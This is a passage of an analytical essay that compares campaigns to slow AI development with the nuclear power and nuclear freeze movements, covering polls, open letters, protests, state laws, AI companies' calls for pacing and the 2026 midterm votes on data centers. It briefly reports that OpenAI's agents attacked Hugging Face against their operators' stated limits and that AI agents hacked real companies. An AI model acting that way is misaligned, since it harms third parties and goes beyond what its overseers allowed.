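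People who live near a nuclear plant have good reason to judge it differently from the rest of the country. If a plant supplies a million homes and 10,000 of them are nearby, those 10,000 get 1% of the electricity and face most of the danger. Neighbours may also worry about the value of their houses. Even in 2011, shortly after Fukushima, 53% of Americans called nuclear power safe overall, according to Langer Research, but majorities in both parties opposed building more plants. In a poll cited by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Nuclear Energy*, 60% did not want a plant in their community.

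People who live near a nuclear plant tend to like it. Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy* reports nine surveys of plant neighbours, which have repeatedly found them favourable. The firm has long polled for the nuclear industry, but the finding is plausible. A working plant pays local taxes and wages, its neighbours have seen it run safely, and those who feared it most may have moved away.

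Local opponents could sometimes stop a plant that national opinion would have allowed. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators required plans for evacuating the area around each reactor. In 1983, the county around the Shoreham plant on Long Island decided that no evacuation could work and refused to take part in one. The plant, which had cost more than $5 billion, closed without ever operating commercially.

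### What stopped construction in the United States

Utilities stopped ordering reactors before most Americans turned against them. Post, writing two weeks after Three Mile Island, gave mainly economic reasons for the fall in orders between 1973 and 1978: lower forecasts of electricity demand, longer construction times and higher costs. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand grew much more slowly than utilities had expected. In the second half of 1974 alone, they postponed 94 plants and cancelled 14, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Unleashing Nuclear Power* (1976). Protesters had not yet occupied Seabrook, and no state had voted on nuclear power.

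The case for blaming protest and regulation begins with the rise in construction costs. Economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cited by the Federal Reserve Bank, found that the components of nuclear plants were getting cheaper after inflation. Labour per kilowatt was set to rise from 3.5 hours for plants opening in the 1970s to 8.5 hours for those opening in the 1980s, but large projects of every kind had labour problems. The economists attributed the excess rise in nuclear costs mainly to delays and design changes that arose from the dispute over safety. Reactors ordered in 1965 took an average of 85 months to build, and those ordered in 1969 took 115. Construction costs for coal plants rose less than half as fast as those for nuclear plants.

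High interest rates made each of those delays more expensive. If a utility spreads its spending evenly over construction, it pays interest on the average dollar for half of that time. At 5% interest, a plant that takes 85 months then costs about $1.19 for every dollar of building work, and one that takes 115 months costs $1.26, or 6% more. At 12%, a rate closer to those of the early 1980s, the plants cost $1.49 and $1.72, a difference of 15%. Opponents who delayed a plant by two years therefore did far more financial damage in 1981 than they could have done in 1965, and that damage can't sensibly be divided between the opponents and the interest rates.

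Protesters caused only part of the delay, and some of it was useful. Post notes that opponents who intervened in licensing hearings brought about important safety changes, such as emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. Regulators would presumably have required some of these changes anyway once engineers had more experience with large reactors.

Rough comparisons suggest that nuclear plants can become too expensive without a protest movement, but the American movement probably made them so sooner and to a greater degree. In France, where protesters had little influence over licensing and one state-owned utility built standard designs, the energy economist Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that costs had still risen, though much less than in the United States. In the US state of Georgia, two reactors that opened in 2023 and 2024 faced little protest but were about seven years late and cost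 more than twice the original estimate.

The industry won the votes of 1976 by two to one but still had almost no new customers two years later. Voters' refusal to ban reactors did not give utilities a reason to build them. The Federal Reserve Bank had expected the votes to discourage opponents, shorten the delays and restore nuclear power's cost advantage.

### The return of support, and the cost of stopping

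American opinion of nuclear power has followed energy prices as well as accidents. In Gallup's 2015 poll, 51% were in favour and 43% opposed. A year later 54% were opposed, the first majority against it since Gallup began asking in 1994 (Common Dreams, 2016). There had been no accident in between, but petrol had become cheap. By 2025 support in Gallup's poll was 61%, close to its record. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who wanted more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, and that it rose in both parties.

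One likely reason is electricity demand, which began to grow again in the 2020s after more than a decade of little change, partly because of AI data centers. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the power from a second reactor at Three Mile Island, which had run safely until its owner closed it for economic reasons in 2019. The owner now plans to restart it. Polls cannot isolate the effect of demand, though, because worries about climate change and dependence on foreign gas grew over the same years, and most adults under 40 have no memory of Chernobyl.

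Many people have also come to believe that stopping nuclear power caused harm, as supporters of nuclear power said from the start. In 1976, the Federal Reserve Bank reported their claim that generating electricity from coal would kill about 100 times as many people as generating it from uranium, even allowing for an occasional catastrophe. Later research mostly supports the claim that coal is deadlier, though not the exact ratio. In 2013, Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. In 2022, Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out was causing about 1,100 additional deaths a year, because coal replaced much of the lost electricity.

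Many opponents of nuclear power wanted solar power or lower consumption, not coal. But in polls after Three Mile Island, large majorities of the public they had alarmed preferred coal to nuclear power. People could imagine a rare nuclear disaster, and they feared it more than the steady, unseen deaths from coal.

Opponents of slowing AI make the same argument about delayed medicines. Their version is weaker because nobody can yet count the deaths that advanced AI would cause or prevent, whereas researchers can compare deaths from Chernobyl with deaths from coal smoke. Decades of safe operation eventually reassured people about reactors, but a safe record for today's AI would be little evidence that far more capable systems are safe.

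### The nuclear weapons freeze

People's attachment to benefits cannot explain every failed campaign, because the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals threatened no consumer benefit. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Around 70% of Americans agreed in polls, and in June 1982 up to a million people rallied in New York.

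That November the question was on the ballot in nine states. *A strong vote for nuclear freeze*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported early counts in which only Arizona was rejecting it. California, where the freeze led 52% to 48% with a quarter of the vote counted, also approved it. The votes were not binding. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons. President Reagan, who said a freeze would lock the country into inferiority, won 49 states in 1984.

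Voters supported the nuclear weapons freeze without making it a condition of their vote for president. The freeze also required the Soviet Union's agreement, and Americans who distrusted the Soviets could support a freeze in principle and still want Reagan to negotiate it.

The movement may also have contributed to the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their land-based medium-range missiles. Some historians believe public pressure pushed Reagan towards negotiation, while others credit his military build-up or the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

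### Accidents, sites and rivals in the case of AI

The attack on Hugging Face was more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl. A system did what its operators had said it would not do, but no one died, and people could take it as a warning or as proof that such failures are manageable. Almost every American had heard of Three Mile Island within weeks, whereas most participants in Engagious' groups did not know about the Hugging Face attack. If AI follows the same course as nuclear power, an incident that everyone hears about could change opinion sharply, but half of that change could disappear within a year. Only an accident with many visible victims would be likely to do more, but campaigners cannot hope for one and might not survive it.

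Data centers give opponents of AI a local target, as reactors once did for opponents of nuclear power, and voters have so far been much harder on them than voters in 1976 were on nuclear power. But delay should hurt AI companies less than it hurt utilities. Utilities borrowed money to build reactors, which took up to ten years, and they could not move their customers. A data center takes a few years at most, and its owner can often pay in cash and serve users from another state or country. Blocking a reactor also removed the danger to its neighbours, but blocking a data center does not protect anyone from a superintelligence trained elsewhere.

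Local and state rules may still be worth having, especially if they have an economic justification. In 1983 the US Supreme Court held that only the federal government could regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants. But it upheld California's law on nuclear waste because the state had an economic reason for it. A plant with nowhere to put its waste might have to shut down and leave customers to pay for it. If Congress gave the federal government sole authority over the safety of AI models, states might likewise keep authority over land, water and electricity prices.

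Competition between countries makes AI harder to stop than nuclear power was. Austria could leave its Zwentendorf plant idle whatever its neighbours did, and lost only the electricity, but a country that slowed AI alone would achieve little. Campaigners for an AI treaty therefore have to deal with a distrusted rival, as the freeze campaign did, and with a public that wants what the technology provides, as the antinuclear movement did.

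## What advocates of a slowdown have tried

Campaigners who want AI slowed have had less than four years, whereas the campaigns against smoking and nuclear power lasted decades. In that time they have written open letters, marched, gone on hunger strike, lobbied legislators and looked for allies among people with other complaints about AI. No government has ordered a general slowdown, but by September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were saying publicly that someone should control the pace of AI development.

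### Open letters

The main purpose of an open letter is to let people who cannot judge a danger themselves see who takes it seriously. It also shows each expert how many colleagues agree, which makes speaking up less risky.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months that outsiders could verify and that included "all key actors". If the companies did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for the most advanced systems. A week later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the request did not apply to products already on the market or to AI research as a whole.

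More than 30,000 people signed the letter within six months, but no company paused. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported that Silicon Valley did not heed the call. Within days of the letter, about 30% of respondents to the Chinese survey in the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) had said they did not believe a pause would be effective.

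Wilson defends the letter in *Effective AI Outreach*, arguing that it moved the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians consider acceptable, and so led to the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain, and an American executive order on AI, both in late 2023. That is possible, but politicians had reason to take up the subject even without the letter, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than four months before it and GPT-4 eight days before it.

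In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it, including the heads of AI companies. But a government could also endorse it without changing anything. Campaigners did gain an admission of the risk from the companies, and they have quoted it to legislators ever since.

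The Future of Life Institute sought support from across the political spectrum for the superintelligence statement of October 2025. According to Hardin, signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 names at the launch. The Future of Life Institute claimed over 15,000 by that evening, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported more than 50,000. The total has since reached 134,015, over four times as many as signed the 2023 letter. But signing online takes only a minute, and even if every signatory were an American adult, they would make up only about 1 in 2,000 American adults.

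"Pacing the Frontier" had far fewer signatories, but they worked for the AI companies themselves. It launched on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatories (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. akrolsmir's copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) shows that 267 of them, almost a quarter, signed anonymously. Some employees evidently thought signing by name could harm them, even though their own bosses were signing.

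The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, called the employees' letter the most important open letter in years. The signatories asked the government to help build tools for a slowdown. These tools matter because of the companies' situation, which Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A sceptic would answer that the signatories committed themselves to nothing, and Axios also reports that OpenAI helped to shape the wording.

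Suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. A promise to slow down only if the other does too removes the risk of getting 0, but each company has to be able to check that the other has kept its promise. The signatories want a way to check this.

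Warnings might also matter to the companies themselves. If a company came to believe that racing while the other slowed down could destroy it along with everyone else, it might value that outcome at 2 instead of 4, to use the same invented numbers. It would then prefer to slow down whenever it was confident that the other would.

### Marches, hunger strikes and blockades

Protesting takes more effort than signing a statement, so it should be better evidence of how much people care. Protests can also attract reporters and embarrass companies. PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, organises most of the marches in Britain, and a group called Stop the AI Race organises those in San Francisco.

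A PauseAI protest in London in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. In February 2026, more than 300 marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta there, in what PauseAI (2026) called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. San Francisco's largest march was on 11 July 2026. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) put the crowd at about 400, but Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* put it at just over 200. In September, about two dozen people attended a rally at a technology conference, according to Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026).

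| When and where | People | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025, London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026, London | About 300 at the peak, 500 over the whole day | Transformer; the second figure is an organiser's |
| March 2026, San Francisco | Nearly 200 | The organiser, quoted by Financial Express |
| 11 July 2026, San Francisco | About 400, or just over 200 | Financial Express; Hindustan Times |
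| 17 September 2026, San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| Mid-November 2026, San Francisco | About 150 | enikos.gr |

The July march happened on the day OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, before the public knew about it. Later crowds in San Francisco were smaller, which suggests that the attack did not bring many new people into the movement, although the September rally was on a Thursday morning, when most people with jobs can't attend. London may have done better, since Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported "hundreds" of marchers at a demonstration after the attack. The nationwide protest in October, covered in KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), shows that organisers could by then act in several cities at once. None of these crowds came close to the size of the 1982 rally for the nuclear freeze, which drew up to a million people.

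One difficulty is that the marchers want different things. The London march in February brought PauseAI together with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants citizens' assemblies with legal power over how companies develop AI. Some marchers told Transformer that most uses of AI are frivolous, and one suggested licensing only legitimate uses. Stop the AI Race, by contrast, would stop only the training of more capable systems and let people keep using existing ones. A passer-by who likes chatbots might support that demand but be put off by the licensing idea, and might not know which of them the march was for.

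Stop the AI Race has made its demand easy for companies to accept by asking the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same. Its leader, the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in September 2025, while another activist, Guido Reichstadter, did the same outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. In January 2026 a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, about a collective pause, and he replied, "I think so." Campaigners can fairly count this as progress because they can now quote his answer. But Hassabis did not sign a commitment, and his answer risked little as long as his rivals refused.

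Stop AI, a smaller American group that Reichstadter co-founded, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of its members. These protests bring publicity but can frighten people. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence.

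Research on other movements suggests that disruptive protest can make the protesters unpopular and still help more moderate groups. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme actions such as blocking highways reduced support for the movements that used them. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found in two online experiments with 2,772 people that a radical group increased support for a moderate one in the same movement. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental group.

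These results may not apply to AI. Most people in Britain already knew Friends of the Earth, but few Americans could name a moderate organisation that works on AI safety, so there may be no group to receive the extra support. In the experiments, moderates gained from the radicals' tactics but not from their demands, which suggests that a blockade might help moderate AI groups but that more radical demands alone would not.

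### Briefing politicians

ControlAI, a non-profit based in London, has mostly tried to persuade politicians in person rather than mobilize crowds. It believes that few politicians have ever heard the argument that AI could cause extinction, and that many would take it seriously if someone explained it to them. It also expects each politician who publicly acknowledges the risk to make it safer for others to do so.

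Between late 2024 and May 2025, one ControlAI staff member briefed more than 70 politicians from the British Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She reported that very few were up to date on AI. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. PauseAI's volunteers have tried the same method on a smaller scale. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that several people arranged meetings with their own members of the European Parliament after attending an event with Brando Benifei, who helped lead the parliament's work on the EU's AI Act.

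The Labour Party promised in 2024 to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but by September 2026 its government had not introduced a bill to do so. ControlAI's critics can say that a politician gives up nothing by signing a statement, and that in Britain ministers decide which bills Parliament has time for. The group's best answer is that if a government changed its mind, perhaps after an accident, a hundred supporters would already be in place, though nobody can test this claim until that happens.

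### From a pause to disclosure

By September 2023, six months after its letter calling for a pause, the Future of Life Institute was recommending other policies. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) proposed that owners of very large amounts of computing power should register them, that auditors should examine powerful systems, and that companies should have to prove such a system safe to get a licence to release it. If no company could prove that, the licence requirement would in effect be a pause. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said governments needed the ability to stop dangerous development and that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now".

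State legislators have proposed measures more limited than a general slowdown. In 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, sponsored SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire an independent auditor. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. It passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

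Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It omits the earlier bill's independent audits and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred the release of some dangerous models, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI safety law, SB 315.

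| Date | Demand or law | What companies would have to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No company paused |
| September 2023 | Future of Life Institute's recommendations | Register computing power, undergo audits, prove safety to get a licence | No US licensing law |
| 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Write a safety plan, hire auditors, hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk | Veto |
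| 2025 | California's SB 53 | Publish safety practices and report serious incidents | Law |

Disclosure does little to slow a company down directly, since it takes only a few staff and causes some embarrassment. Its supporters argue that officials cannot stop something they know nothing about, and that compulsory incident reports will provide the evidence for stricter laws. Campaigners who oppose this approach worry that politicians will consider the subject dealt with.

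The sponsors of the state laws no longer think disclosure is enough. On 3 September 2026, five legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with independent checks of each company's compliance (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wrote that coordinated efforts to control the pace were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that the technology was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Their appeal has no legal force. It is striking mainly because these politicians had taken the moderate route and succeeded in passing laws.

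### Borrowing other people's causes

Few people vote on the basis of extinction risk, so campaigners have looked for partners with larger followings, such as trade unions, child-safety groups and people who oppose data centers. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute brought conservative, progressive and civil society groups together behind a set of "pro-human" principles, and it later gathered more than 650 people for a meeting in Washington. It has launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal rules. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

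These alliances have worked best when blocking measures they oppose. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Unions, child-safety groups, state officials and AI safety organisations all objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. The groups did not need to agree on what states should do with the power they kept. The victory was incomplete, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

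When advocates' partners ask for something new, each wants a different remedy. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI, but those limits did not affect the pace of frontier development. The Florida project may help distressed teenagers, but it does not restrict what AI companies can train.

The data center moratorium that Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 comes closest to uniting these causes, because frontier AI needs data centers. Anton Leicht, a think-tank researcher and commentator, notes in *Press Play To Continue* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with the sponsors' concerns. But moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the bill within hours, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate,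 so a bill that divides Democrats has little chance of passing.

### When the companies asked

In June 2026 AI companies themselves began to call for a slower pace. Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Later that month OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In late July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI.

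Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries then cooperate. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed about the pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

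These calls may be marketing or a way to keep out competitors, as people suspected of the companies' earlier warnings. But a company that only wanted publicity would not need to let outsiders examine its work. Altman also told reporters that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had led OpenAI to pause its own training. The two September commitments do not prove that the calls are sincere, because evaluators can watch a company without slowing it, and neither Amodei nor Altman promised to slow down alone.

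An industry agreement to slow AI development would probably need the federal government's help, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law, and American companies cannot bind Chinese ones. Trump refused to help, vowing never to "stifle" AI and saying the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The companies had asked for help with the pace of development, but the accord gave them a milder version of a bill California's legislature passed in 2024, and it is not legally binding.

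Trump turned down the heads of three leading AI companies, which is evidence against the idea that the industry buys whatever policy it wants. But the industry is larger than those three. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. Investors, chip makers and any president who wants share prices to rise have an interest in fast AI development, even when an AI company's chief executive has doubts.

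### Is a pause a bad thing to ask for?

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction have argued since 2023 about whether to ask for a pause. In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, Clare (2023) recommended learning from people who block new housing. They usually ask for affordable homes, attractive streets and protection for wildlife rather than saying they oppose houses. If those conditions make building impossible, that looks like the developer's problem. Campaigners could similarly ask AI companies to prove that their models are safe. Few people would object to that, and a company that failed would have to stop.

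Surveys partly support Clare, because voters prefer safety standards to a ban when they can choose. The comparison with housing is weaker, because a town that builds no houses does not fall behind a rival country, and housebuilders are far less powerful than AI companies. Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops named their target openly, and some of them won. Critics can also object on principle that someone who believes AI companies should stop, but asks only for audits, is hiding a view that the public might want to know about.

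Leicht makes the most detailed case against asking for a pause, and addresses it to people who share the fear of catastrophe. He thinks a pause would need an alliance of the populist left and right, which moderates in Congress distrust. Proposals that Sanders and Hawley have both backed, such as a cap on credit card interest, have had little success. Moderates who want to look sensible can then condemn the pause to show that their own proposals are not hostile to technology.

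Leicht is more worried about what would happen if the alliance won. He expects safety campaigners to be its weakest members, because more voters are motivated by jobs, electricity prices and dislike of technology companies than by safety. Politicians who wanted a result before the next election would pass a domestic halt and leave the treaty for later. Computing power, money and researchers would then move abroad, perhaps to countries that care less about safety. Leicht thinks the present situation is unusually favourable, since democracies control most of the supply chain and several private companies share the lead, so he would rather not disturb it. He proposes transparency rules, then a market for independent assessment, and then narrow laws to fix the problems assessors find.

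Even some people who are sympathetic to a pause accept part of this. *We're Not Ready* says a pause would be harmful if it rested on executive orders that the next president could cancel, was patchily enforced and left progress in chips and algorithms untouched. If the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold each year, a two-year pause on training alone would let companies resume with a run 16 times as large. The next model might then be a bigger jump than any before it, with less chance to learn from the steps in between. This is an argument against pausing, but also for including chips in a pause, as Krueger and others want.

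Advocates of a pause answer that extreme demands change what counts as moderate. Climate activists often give the example of Extinction Rebellion, which demanded in 2018 that Britain reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2025. The next year Britain adopted a target of 2050. Leicht replies that this works only if moderates share the radicals' aim and want a gentler version of it. He saw no such moderates on AI in the spring of 2026, only opponents. He adds that a partial pause could make things worse, whereas a partial climate policy still reduces emissions.

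Events have since weakened Leicht's claim about moderates. Within six months, the sponsors of three moderate state laws and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were all calling for a controlled pace, a gentler version of what PauseAI wants. But they were hardly following the protesters. Bores and colleagues cited AI agents that had hacked real companies, and Anthropic cited AI's growing role in building AI. Leicht's main prediction still holds after Trump's refusal, since Congress has not come close to passing a pause.

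The two sides disagree more about how much time is left than about tactics. Leicht's three steps could take years, and he believes there is enough time for them. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 would see little point in building a market for assessors that might be ready only by then, and might prefer a small chance of a treaty to a good chance of a disclosure law. Someone who expects it in 2045 has time to win a series of modest laws and would lose a lot by discrediting the cause early.

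### What would have happened anyway

Campaign records show what people did, such as how many signed, marched or voted for a bill, but not directly what difference it made, because nobody can observe the same years without the campaign. For example, Extinction Rebellion launched on 31 October 2018, two weeks after British ministers had asked their official advisers about a date for the country's net zero target. The protests may have sped up the decision or made it stricter, but they cannot have started the process.

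The dates rule out some explanations for the change in the AI companies' position. Anthropic called for a way to pause in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have caused that call. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI revealed its agents' part in the attack. The revelation probably helped to attract signatures, but organising such a letter usually takes longer than a week. Amodei signed the letter 17 days after protesters chanted obscenities about him at the July march in San Francisco. The timing is not enough to show that the chants influenced him, though years of argument from the same movement may have had some effect.

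Comparing places is also an unreliable way to judge lobbying. ControlAI has won the support of over 100 British parliamentarians, but Britain has no frontier AI law and California does. This is weak evidence about lobbying because California state senator Scott Wiener can introduce his own bills, while most British parliamentarians depend on ministers to give theirs time for debate.

Failure is also hard to interpret. If a campaign doubled the chance of an international treaty from 2% to 4%, there would still be a 96% chance of no treaty, in which case the campaign would look useless.

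Campaigners could measure some of their smaller effects. A group planning to brief 200 legislators could brief a random 100 first, then compare how many in each half spoke publicly about AI or supported a bill over the next six months. If 20 of the briefed legislators did so, compared with 8 of the others, the group would have good evidence that its briefings changed what legislators do in public, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. It still would not know whether the briefings led to a law.

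## The 2026 midterm elections and the vote on data centers

In June 2025, respondents to the survey that Trippenbach and colleagues used still ranked AI below problems such as war and unemployment. In November 2026, more than half of American voters said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote for Congress. Voters also voted against the data center industry on almost every local ballot measure.

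### From a minor issue to a campaign issue

A year before the midterms, data centers had already come up in a few state elections. Fortune (2025) suggested that the issue had mattered to voters in states where companies planned large sites and electricity rates had risen, but no exit poll had included a question about it.

By September 2026 candidates across the country were arguing about data centers, yet few voters put them first. The New York Times and Siena University polled 1,503 likely voters early that month and found that the economy and foreign policy mattered more to most of them, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). In an NBC News poll in October, 3% called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours building them, says nobody would have given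 that answer in 2024. It adds that many voters worry about data centers because of electricity prices and may have chosen the cost of living instead.

The 2025 survey was about the use of AI and the NBC poll was about data centers, so these polls do not form a trend. Someone who feared losing a job to AI might not have thought of data centers.

Polls find much larger numbers when voters don't have to choose between issues. In late September, nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac University that they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But the question didn't include the candidate's other positions, and a voter who likes guardrails may still reject a candidate who would raise taxes.

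### What voters told the exit poll

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters said data centers were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Seventy-six percent said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC, MS Now and the Associated Press all paid for one survey by the research firm SSRS, as AP explains, so such figures published under their different names are not results from separate polls. CNBC is not on that list, but it reported the same total of 56%, according to Talking Points Memo's *Americans Brought Their Righteous Anger Toward Big Tech Oligarchs and Data Centers*, so it probably used the same data.

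Most of the interviews took place online or by phone, not at polling stations. SSRS planned to question about 75,000 voters this way between 22 October and Election Day, and about 25,000 in person in 15 states. It recruited some of the online participants through advertising rather than at random, then weighted the answers to correct for this. With so many interviews, the 56% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the question was still ambiguous.

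News reports describe the question differently. Nazzaro and Frazin write only of data centers, as does CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). A reporter's summary in Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) lists the item as "AI & data centers", along with four others:

| Factor in the vote | Crucial or major | Minor or none |
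|---|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% | 10% |
| Cost of living | 89% | 11% |
| Iran war | 74% | 26% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% | 27% |
| AI and data centers | 56% | 44% |

If the summary reflects the wording, a voter worried about superintelligence and one worried about a water bill would have given the same answer, and nobody can tell afterwards which concern was behind it.

The shares in the middle column add up to 382%, so the average voter called nearly four of the five factors crucial or major. AI and data centers came last. CBS News (2026) reported that when voters had to pick a single issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. The exit poll is good evidence that voters had come to care about AI or data centers, but it does not show that many of them would have changed their vote over either.

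Concern also differed by party. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the voters who called the issue crucial or major were Democrats and one-third were Republicans. If the electorate had been split equally between the parties, about 75% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans would have held that view. The voters most likely to be influenced by the issue were therefore mostly people who would have voted Democratic anyway.

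### Forty-one local votes

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers, and in 40 of them they favoured new limits or requirements. This count comes from National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), published after officials had counted the votes on all 41, and matches the tally by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

Other counts differ mainly because they came earlier or covered more. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* used a tracker that listed 45 measures, five of which had no results by the morning after the election. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's count for the whole year, which was at least 50 measures. Of the 47 that had been decided, 46 went in favour of limits. The extra measures include a ban that Monterey Park, California, passed in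 June by 86% to 14%, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

The measures ranged from permanent bans to questions with no legal force. The table gives examples, including two bans reported in Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026).

| Place | What voters decided | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urbana, Ohio | Ban | 76% for | Engadget |
| Hubbard, Ohio | Ban | 77% for | Engadget |
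| Edgewater, Florida | Ban on new data centers | 77% for | Truthout |
| Alhambra, California | Ban on new data centers | 82% for | Truthout |
| Oxford County, Maine | Halt to development and permits for 180 days | 76% for | Talking Points Memo |
| Morgan, Illinois | Advice to county officials to restrict data centers | 88% for | Talking Points Memo |
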